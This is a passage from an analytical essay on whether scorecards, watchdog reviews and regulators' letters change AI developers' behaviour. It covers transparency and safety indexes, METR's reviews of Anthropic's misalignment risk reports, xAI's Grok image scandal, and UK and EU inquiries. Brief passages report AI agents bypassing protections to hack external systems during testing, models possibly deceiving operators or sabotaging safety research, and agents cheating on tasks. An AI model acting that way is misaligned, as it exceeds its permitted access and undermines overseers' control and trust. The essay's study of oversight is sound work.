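The named companies had unusually favourable conditions for correcting the fault. Anyone could measure it, engineers could fix it in months, and a more accurate product is easier to sell. Few of frontier developers' most important duties have all three features.

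### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have run the longest series of scores for AI developers. They list 100 kinds of information about how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it, and give the company one point for each kind it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions so far.

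| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Top score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six |

A change of method caused much of the rise in 2024. In the first edition, companies earned points only for information they had already made public. In the next edition, they could also submit a report containing information they had not yet published, which the researchers then released. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models. Some earned points simply by stating that they used no human labour to create training data. AI21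 Labs gained 50 points, while OpenAI gained one.

This is still good evidence that a scorecard can get information out of companies, because the companies wrote the reports for the index. It is weaker evidence that bad publicity was the reason, since a polite request and a convenient form may have been enough.

For the 2025 edition, the researchers set stricter criteria and added four companies. Five companies from the 2024 edition dropped out, and fewer companies cooperated. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four new companies scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the mean would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of its 17-point fall. Stricter criteria explain part of the rest, but nobody has calculated how much.

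Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but none of them in 2025. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI, and Mistral's fell by 37 points. Meta and OpenAI had led the six companies that appear in every edition, but by 2025 they held the bottom two places in that group.

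Companies could also decline to take part, whereas a regulator with the power to demand documents would not need their agreement. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74 percent agreed to submit a report in 2024 and only 30 percent in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped participating.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025. They are the five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid the bottom but see no reward for reaching the top. If so, the ranking puts less pressure on a company whenever its rivals become more secretive, because the company can then disclose less without coming last.

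The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may insist on documentation. If so, the prospect of losing customers (*C*) encourages disclosure, as the theory predicts. But these companies compete less at the frontier, so their technical details may be less useful to rivals.

The index may have had more influence through the law. Wan and colleagues report that the EU's transparency rules for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress both drew on the first edition. In that case, the researchers' scores helped create duties that an authority can enforce, which raises *pL* even though the researchers can't enforce anything themselves.

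### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades developers on safety. The grades are meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", according to its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had described the first edition more gently, saying "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody" (IEEE Spectrum, quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, an online forum post).

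In that first edition, in late 2024, Anthropic ranked first among six companies with a C, and Meta failed. Anthropic's grade rose to C+ in July 2025, and no company has scored higher since. For the latest edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
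| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The mean score in July 2026 was 1.27, a D. Small changes in grade mean little because scores can fall close to a cutoff. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02, and Google DeepMind kept its C by 0.01.

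Meta and xAI both had a D in December 2025 and then moved in opposite directions, so publicity alone can't explain both changes. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the reviewers found no progress to praise.

Legal requirements may explain part of Meta's improvement. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Over the same period, all but xAI weakened or dropped promises to unilaterally stop development if their models became too dangerous. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

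So companies did more where the law was about to require it than where only their reputation was at stake. The law may not explain the whole difference, because publishing a document costs a developer very little, while halting development in a race could cost it billions. In the inequality, *c* was small for the frameworks and enormous for the pauses. Reputation might have been enough to make companies publish the frameworks and could still have failed to make them keep their promises to pause.

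The lowest grades have consistently been for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that in December 2025 Meta, DeepSeek and xAI received some of the worst possible grades in this area. Seven months later all three had an F, and the best grade any company received was a D+.

### Checking companies against their own promises

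Some outsiders check whether companies have kept their own promises, so they don't have to invent a standard. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody was assigned to monitor compliance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent.

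Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it lists fit the lower figure.) Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A company gains from advertising its model's abilities but gains little from describing its security measures.

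A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may guard its weights well without disclosing how, and Wang and colleagues accept that too much openness about security could defeat its purpose. Some of the 11 companies mostly don't develop their own models. Some high scores are also generous. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92 percent partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically.

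Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the answers, even though the questions were yes-or-no. Random answers would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments, and recommend that future ones say what evidence would count as fulfilment. Because they scored the companies only once, the study can't show whether the commitments changed anything.

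California's SB 53 makes large developers' own safety frameworks binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides.

OpenAI had classified the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

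OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

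The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The accusation therefore remains one group's reading of a disputed text, not an official finding. It still shows how public frameworks help outsiders, since the Midas Project had no inside information and needed only to compare two documents that OpenAI had published. It also shows how a developer can defend itself when the rule it wrote is unclear.

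### METR's reviews and Anthropic's training delay

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examines companies much more closely than the scorecards do. Anthropic writes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR publishes its judgement of whether the evidence supports the argument.

These reviews can lead developers to revise their reports. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later draft. METR (2026) expected similar revisions in May, after it reviewed a section on the automation of AI research. The link between criticism and response is unusually direct here, although the revisions concern what Anthropic wrote about its models, not how it built them.

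METR's most critical review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October 2026. It considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody had intended. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

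Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut parts of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But even a rarely used veto can distort the public record, because outsiders see only the reviews the company allows to be published.

Closer access has given reviewers more information, but readers have had to take more of the findings on trust. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. On the same day METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much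 AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company was holding back its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls for laws to slow AI development and describes steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He adds that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay.

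METR criticised Anthropic's case for the safety of its models, and 41 days later the company announced a delay to make its next model safer. The criticism may not have caused the delay, since Anthropic was under several other pressures at the time.

Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had already slowed some training after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. Amodei had published his first essay in favour of a slower pace that month. Anthropic had also signed the White House accord and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a researcher's resignation had drawn attention to the dangers of its work. Any of these could have led to the delay without METR.

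A company that sees a finding in private can also respond before it is published, so the publication date is a poor guide to when the finding began to influence the company. Anthropic announced METR's deeper access on 15 October, five days before the critical review came out. The publicity cannot have caused that decision, but the criticism might have, because Anthropic had the right to read the review before publication. However, Anthropic had already promised stronger outside assessment in September, so the criticism may not have been the reason.

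Amodei's statement could be true even if METR's criticism influenced him, because a critical review is not an incident. Chief executives also have reason to present a costly decision as their own idea. An internal record citing the review would be good evidence that it caused the delay, as would a comparison with similar developers that METR had not reviewed. Outsiders have no such record, and one delay at one company doesn't allow a comparison.

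If the review did contribute, it helped secure a bigger sacrifice from a developer than the scorecards ever have. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The benefit to the public may be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but says it does not go far enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

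### Better scores without safer models

A company can look for the easiest way to raise its score. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of its suggestions would bring real change, such as ending the power of OpenAI's leaders to override the company's safety advisers. A company can meet others by producing a document, which may not change how it behaves. For example, the reviewers thought Meta's written policy on whistleblowing was reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that bars criticism.

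Tests of the models themselves can fail in the same way. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on the tests developers report.

Disclosure is also different from safety. A developer could earn a point for transparency by fully describing a reckless practice, while a careful developer that kept its methods secret would earn nothing. The AI Safety Index looks at conduct more broadly, but eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that its grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The best defence of disclosure is that it lets other people check what developers do. The Midas Project's complaint, for example, depended on OpenAI having published its framework.

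Rankings also depend heavily on the criteria, so a developer with a bad result can usually point to a better one. OpenAI came first in the study of the White House commitments and near the bottom of the long-running companies in the 2025 transparency index. IBM set the record in that index but scored zero for protecting model weights.

The safety index is especially open to this kind of dispute because each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether the seven reviewers agreed. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", and a company that considers defence work legitimate will not accept that as a failure of safety. Some reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded the advocacy group Encode, whose general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's defence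 of GPT-5.3-Codex. Their campaigning doesn't make the grades wrong, but Sherman's theory of defiance predicts that a company will ignore critics it regards as opponents.

Direct measurements of behaviour depend less on opinion. An evaluator could give every developer's AI agents the same scenarios, record how often each agent cheats on its task, and publish the rates. Testing each model separately would also reveal differences between models from the same company that a single grade for the company would not show.

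Such figures would provide the baseline that Raji and Buolamwini lacked for Amazon and Kairos. A later test would show whether the worst performers had improved. Some would probably improve anyway as the technology advanced, and others might train their models on the published scenarios. The evaluator could detect this training by keeping some scenarios secret. Suppose cheating falls from 30 to 10 percent on the public scenarios but only from 30 to 22 percent on equally difficult secret ones. Then 12 of the 20 percentage points come from preparing for the test, and at most 8 from better behaviour in general.

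To find out how much of those 8 points came from publicity, the evaluator would also need developers it had tested but not yet named. It could test newcomers twice, several months apart, before publishing anything about them, and compare their progress with that of the companies it had already named. The answer would be rough because there are so few frontier developers, and customers would not know about any model that cheats until the results were published.

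## Official letters, investigations and published findings against AI developers

Unlike the groups that publish scorecards, a regulator that criticises a developer can usually also sue it, fine it or block its product. Since the end of 2025, authorities in several countries have publicly warned or questioned the companies behind the best-known chatbots. Some published a demand and then negotiated, as California did with xAI. Others questioned developers in private and published something later, as the UK's privacy regulator did with ten of xAI's rivals.

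### Grok's sexualised images

xAI gave Grok's image generator a "spicy mode" for explicit content and used it as a selling point, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). In late December 2025, users of X, the social network that xAI owns, began asking Grok to undress the people in ordinary photographs. Grok posted many of the results in public replies. In one analysis of 20,000 images that it generated between Christmas and New Year, more than half showed people in minimal clothing, and some of those people appeared to be children.

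The table sets official actions beside the changes that X announced.

| Date in 2026 | Official action | Change by X |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India gives X 72 hours to act; French ministers alert prosecutors | None |
| 5 January | The European Commission condemns the images; Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacts X | None |
| 9 January | British ministers say they would support blocking X | Only paying subscribers can use Grok's image tool in public replies |
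| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | None |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | None |
| 14 January | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opens an investigation | Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |
| 16 January | Bonta sends his cease-and-desist letter | None |
| 23 January | 35 attorneys general publish a letter to xAI; Malaysia lifts its block | None |
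| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation under the Digital Services Act | None |
| 3 February | The UK's privacy regulator opens investigations of X and xAI | None |

X's first change came after a week of public criticism and did little, because it just limited the feature to paying users. The second went much further. X said it would block Grok from making such edits for all users, including subscribers, and stop people from generating such images where the law forbids them.

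The dates are too close together to attribute the first change to publicity and the second to the blocks. British ministers were already discussing a block on the day of the first change, and press coverage kept growing until the second. X may also have started work on the wider restriction before Indonesia acted, since filters take time to build.

The design of the second change is better evidence. X applied part of it only where the images were illegal. Victims suffer the same harm in countries with weaker laws, and newspapers there can be just as scathing, so a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to make the change depend on local law. That part of the change looks like a response to legal risk (*pL* in the inequality for warning letters) more than to reputational damage (*R*).

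The blocks also gave governments more to bargain with than criticism alone would have, because they could offer to lift them. Malaysia restored access after X put its new safeguards in place.

Publicity still helped start the legal process. Bonta cited an "avalanche of reports" about the images, and his office took its figures from news coverage and outside analysis. In this case *R* and *p* rose together, because the stories that embarrassed xAI also made legal action more likely.

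Bonta's letter came two days after X's second change, so it can't have caused either change. He had announced his investigation on the day of the second change, but a few hours would hardly have been enough to design new filters. The letter's main effect was to make any further images riskier for xAI. It covered both creating the images and helping others create them.

One law cited in the letter, on unfair business practices, allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 10,000 images as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $25 million, or about 0.1 percent of the $20 billion that xAI had raised from investors that month. The criminal laws that Bonta cited and the possibility that other states would also sue were more serious threats.

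### Whether the conduct stopped

Nine Reuters reporters tested the new restrictions by giving Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking it to make the images sexualised or humiliating. In many of the requests, they told Grok that the person pictured had not consented.

| Dates of test | Requests | Sexualised images | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
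| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The rate fell by 14 percentage points, but with so few requests a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The reporters also chose the wording, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users succeeded. Even so, the filter let through two-thirds of the explicit requests, so it had not stopped the conduct.

Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced nearly as many of the images, but the chatbot still produced them in private conversations. X had therefore fixed the publicly visible part of the problem, as theory predicts of a company that responds to publicity. Victims may never learn that a private image exists, and journalists cannot count such images without running tests.

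In February, well after the five-day deadline in his letter, Bonta was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, according to a Reuters interview in The Standard. He said that xAI had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers generate some sexualised content. He was also still investigating the earlier images, and said that stopping now would not give the company "a pass on what you did".

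If a developer could escape punishment for past conduct by stopping, it could profit from a harmful feature until the first letter arrived. But a company that expects punishment whether or not it stops gains less by stopping quickly, and it has a reason to admit nothing in its replies.

The publicity and the threats together led xAI to make a visible improvement within about two weeks of the first official complaints. xAI did not fully comply, even though the demand was specific and anyone with an account could check whether it had been met. Like WHOOP, xAI changed a contested feature but kept it.

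### Italy's ban and its compulsory publicity campaign

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. In April the Garante published a list of conditions for its return. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after expanding its privacy notices, adding a form for Europeans who did not want their data used for training, and asking Italian users to confirm their age.

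Publicity alone probably doesn't explain that speed. Each day of the block kept OpenAI out of an entire national market, and the conditions were clear and mostly easy to meet. The case is better evidence for combining a block with published conditions for lifting it than for censure.

The Garante also tried to make OpenAI publicise its own use of personal data. The regulator's conditions of April 2023 included a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet to tell people that OpenAI trained its models on their data. In December 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign in the same media to explain how ChatGPT collects data and how people, including non-users, could object.

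Few people read a regulator's website, which weakens ordinary censure. An order like this addresses that problem and also tells people about rights they can then use. But a company that writes its own announcements can make them dull or flattering, so the authority has to approve the content.

OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and appealed. It said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period, which implies revenue of roughly €750,000. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the decision, leaving the Garante without a test of whether compulsory publicity changes conduct. OpenAI had, however, made its April 2023 changes before any court ruled on the matter.

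### Letters from groups of state attorneys general

On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They linked suicides and other deaths to conversations in which chatbots flattered users or encouraged their delusions. They warned that such outputs might break state law and asked the companies to commit to safeguards by 16 January 2026. These included safety tests before release, audits by independent reviewers who could publish without the company's approval, and warnings to users who had seen harmful outputs.

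The letter put little reputational pressure on any one company because 13 companies received the same warning. It gave readers no reason to switch from one recipient to another. It also did not distinguish companies whose chatbots seldom encourage delusions from those whose chatbots often do. A table of test results for each company would have given customers more to act on.

The attorneys general asked the companies for commitments to them, not for public statements. A company could therefore agree, refuse or offer something less without its customers finding out, and the public could not tell which companies had complied when the deadline passed. If the attorneys general had published the replies side by side, refusing would have damaged a company's reputation. Any later change to a chatbot is also weak evidence of compliance, because several of the companies were already adding safeguards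 in response to lawsuits over users' deaths.

The letter had some legal force because each signatory could sue under its own state's consumer protection law. The companies also could not easily withdraw from so many states at once. But The Standard reports that industry groups and some Republican lawmakers wanted California to leave regulation to federal authorities. A company that expected Congress to override the states would have estimated a lower *p*.

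The 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI on 23 January made narrower demands. They asked the company to stop Grok from producing nonconsensual sexual images, remove those that already existed and act against the users who had made them. Outsiders could test whether xAI had met the first demand only because the letter named a company and a specific output. The Reuters reporters did so four days later, and the result was discouraging for xAI.

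Bonta has since begun to build more technical expertise, telling Reuters that his office was "beefing up" its staff through a programme on AI oversight and accountability. That could matter more than another letter, because an office that can test a chatbot itself does not have to wait for a company's confirmation.

### Subpoenas without a finding

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. It was investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

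The FTC had not concluded that either company broke the law, so customers who read the news learned only that the agency had questions. In the deterrence condition, the news mainly raised *q*, the chance of escalation. Anthropic said that the investigation could bring significant costs and lead to changes in how it designs its models. This is evidence that Anthropic takes the threat seriously, but not that it has decided to change anything.

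Publicity at this stage can also discourage honesty, because developers that see candid rivals questioned in public may disclose less. Both companies had disclosed incidents in July 2026. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into a platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic said its models had gained access to three outside organisations, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). An agency that confirms an investigation before reaching any view can't easily offset the effect on disclosure with the lighter penalties for self-reporting that Alexander and Arlen discuss.

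### The UK's ten developers

The ICO, the UK regulator whose trial of reprimands for public bodies had mixed results, moved more slowly with AI developers, beginning with criticism that named no company. *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (Almond, 2024) reported that the ICO had found "a serious lack of transparency" in the industry, especially about training data. Almond, the regulator's executive director for regulatory risk, called on developers to tell people how their information was being used.

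In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise AI developers directly. It chose 11 based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of them had made changes or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

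*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO expected developers that train models on personal data to identify a lawful basis for using the data, tell people about it in a meaningful way, let them exercise their rights, and show that safeguards materially reduce the risk. The changes the firms pledged included clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards.

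Some of these changes were modest, as two examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* show. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain the separate purposes for which it uses personal data when developing a model. Apple said it would add details to its privacy documents and to its legitimate interests assessment, in which a company justifies using people's data without their consent. The details cover why Apple processes training data, its safety measures and the filters it uses to exclude some material.

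These changes may help someone who wants to know whether a developer has used their data. A few lawyers could probably write them in weeks, and neither requires the company to train a model differently. This means *c* in the inequality was small, so even a mild threat could have been enough. The fuller safety frameworks that developers published before their legal deadlines fit the same pattern.

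According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), the ICO accepts that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and has raised the matter with the government. For example, once a model has learned from billions of web pages, a developer can't simply delete one person's details from it. Two years of scrutiny did not resolve this conflict, and a harsher announcement would not have either.

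Some of the ICO's earlier interventions changed more than companies' documents. The ICO's *Millions of UK AI users* (2026) describes changes to products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and says that the ICO's work stopped some uses of data until the organisations could meet their legal obligations. In September 2024, for example, LinkedIn suspended AI training on its UK members' data after the ICO raised concerns. LinkedIn made this concession, a larger one than rewriting a policy, without a fine or a formal finding.

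The Chinese company DeepSeek is the most surprising name on the list, because in January 2025 it told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Twenty months later, DeepSeek was among the companies that had made or promised changes in the UK. Private contact may have been more effective than public confrontation, but the ICO may also have asked for much less.

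### Why xAI was missing

xAI was the eleventh developer. The ICO paused its supervision of the company when it opened formal investigations into X and xAI, which were still under way in October. They concern the companies' use of personal data in Grok and its potential to produce harmful sexualised images and videos.

The ICO could report success with all ten remaining developers partly because the one with the most serious dispute had left the group. The figure also includes promises as well as finished changes, and nobody knows what the ten would have done without the ICO. Several were preparing at the time for the EU's AI Act, which also requires them to disclose information about training data.

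The ICO credited the ten companies with improving but did not say which had broken a rule, or how badly, so its announcement was not censure in the usual sense. A customer could not tell whether Amazon had corrected a serious failing or a vague sentence. The announcement could therefore do little damage to the companies' reputations and may have improved some of them.

If publicity did not persuade the developers, the threat of enforcement probably helped. The ICO promised to keep working with companies that engage constructively, and warned the rest that "we will intervene". Its case against X and xAI made that warning credible to the other ten developers. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect cooperation when a regulator's enforcement pyramid has real sanctions near the top, though the ICO had started its talks with the developers before it opened that case.

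The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of AI agents. In some of the reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and reached external systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

### The EU's unnamed recipients

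The European Commission was asking about the same incidents but would not say whom it had asked. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission had been in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic before its enforcement powers began on 2 August. The Commission wrote in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it still preferred to use these technical compliance dialogues first and expected them to continue or even intensify after that date.

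In some cases the Commission turned to its formal powers within about three weeks. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Other reports give 26 August or 1 September, but those are the dates the news came out. On Wednesday 26 August, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent the requests.

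The Commission says it sent information requests to more than 30 companies. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia. Most of the requests seem to have concerned copyright, according to Euractiv, while a smaller group of developers with the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety. Receiving a request therefore does not mean that the Commission suspected a company of dangerous conduct.

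The safety questions covered protection against model theft by people or AI, outside evaluators' access, and the monitoring of models after release. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Private supervision of those developers had already failed, so the Commission moved up one level of the enforcement pyramid. If they ignore the request, it can send a second one and then fine them for not replying.

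A missing summary is unusually well suited to public censure because anyone can check whether a company has published one. The Commission could have named the companies without revealing any secrets or settling a technical dispute. It did not name them, so customers and copyright holders learned only that some developers had probably failed to comply.

Withholding the companies' names weakens general deterrence less than it might seem. OSHA needed press releases because it could not visit thousands of employers, but the Commission could write directly to more than 30 AI companies, so their managers knew about the new enforcement without news coverage. Only outsiders needed the names, without which they could not reward or punish the companies.

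The Commission was less restrained about the incidents themselves. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. Readers could easily tell which companies Regnier meant, but he was not announcing a finding and had given them no formal chance to reply.

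In October, Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests from the EU AI Office, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The office had judged the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. She had listed the same subjects in August, so Euronews may have been describing the same letters. If so, the recipients stayed anonymous for about seven weeks.

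Both incidents happened during testing, and legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers them. A request is therefore safer than a finding, because the Commission can collect evidence before committing to a reading of the law. The developers may also be facing public criticism for conduct that turns out to be outside the Act.

The requests are too recent to judge by their results, but they have already had one drawback. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These channels may deter breaches more than the requests do, because they make the office more likely to learn of breaches that developers have not disclosed.

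### Speed and cooperation

The results in California and the UK do not show which approach works better. xAI faced public demands because it had already caused a scandal, while the ICO's ten developers were willing to talk. xAI was also asked for a much bigger change. It had to restrict a feature it advertised, while the two documented British changes were to privacy paperwork. Even if both authorities had used the same method, xAI would probably have resisted more than the ten developers did.

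Speed is the clearest advantage of a public demand. X made its main change 12 days after the first official complaints in the table, while the ICO's announcement followed two years of scrutiny. An authority could reasonably publish first when

*h* × (*T* − *t*) > *K*

where *h* is the harm done each day, *T* and *t* are the days that private talks and a public demand would take to end it, and *K* is the value of the information and cooperation the authority would lose by going public.

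For Grok, *h* was very high. The analysis that Bonta's office cited implies at least 10,000 images of people in minimal clothing in about a week, or roughly 1,400 a day. At that rate, Grok would have produced more than 40,000 further images during another month of private talks. Some would have been harmless, but the number of victims would still have been large. An unclear privacy policy does far less damage in a month, so the ICO had less reason to hurry.

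*K* is larger when the authority can't see the problem from outside. Reporters could test Grok with their own photographs, but they can't inspect a developer's defences against theft or read its internal assessments. To examine those, an authority needs documents and staff who will explain them. But private talks help only if the company is candid, and the AI Office found that what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered was not enough.

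An authority can also use both approaches in turn. The ICO is monitoring whether the ten developers keep their promises, and outsiders can check some of these too, for instance by seeing whether Apple's privacy documents describe its exclusion filters. If the ICO published a dated list of the promises each company had kept, a developer that had cooperated in private would still risk its reputation by not following through.

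## Effects on recruitment and retention

A regulator's letter can also lead some of a developer's staff to leave, which is the loss *S* in the deterrence condition. Johnson's workplace-safety study suggested that employers improved partly because they feared how their workers would react to a press release. AI developers should find their researchers' reactions even harder to ignore, because few people can build frontier models and rivals are eager to hire them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that companies recruit from the same small pool, and that departures interrupt projects, unsettle the colleagues who stay and force the company to spend heavily on replacements.

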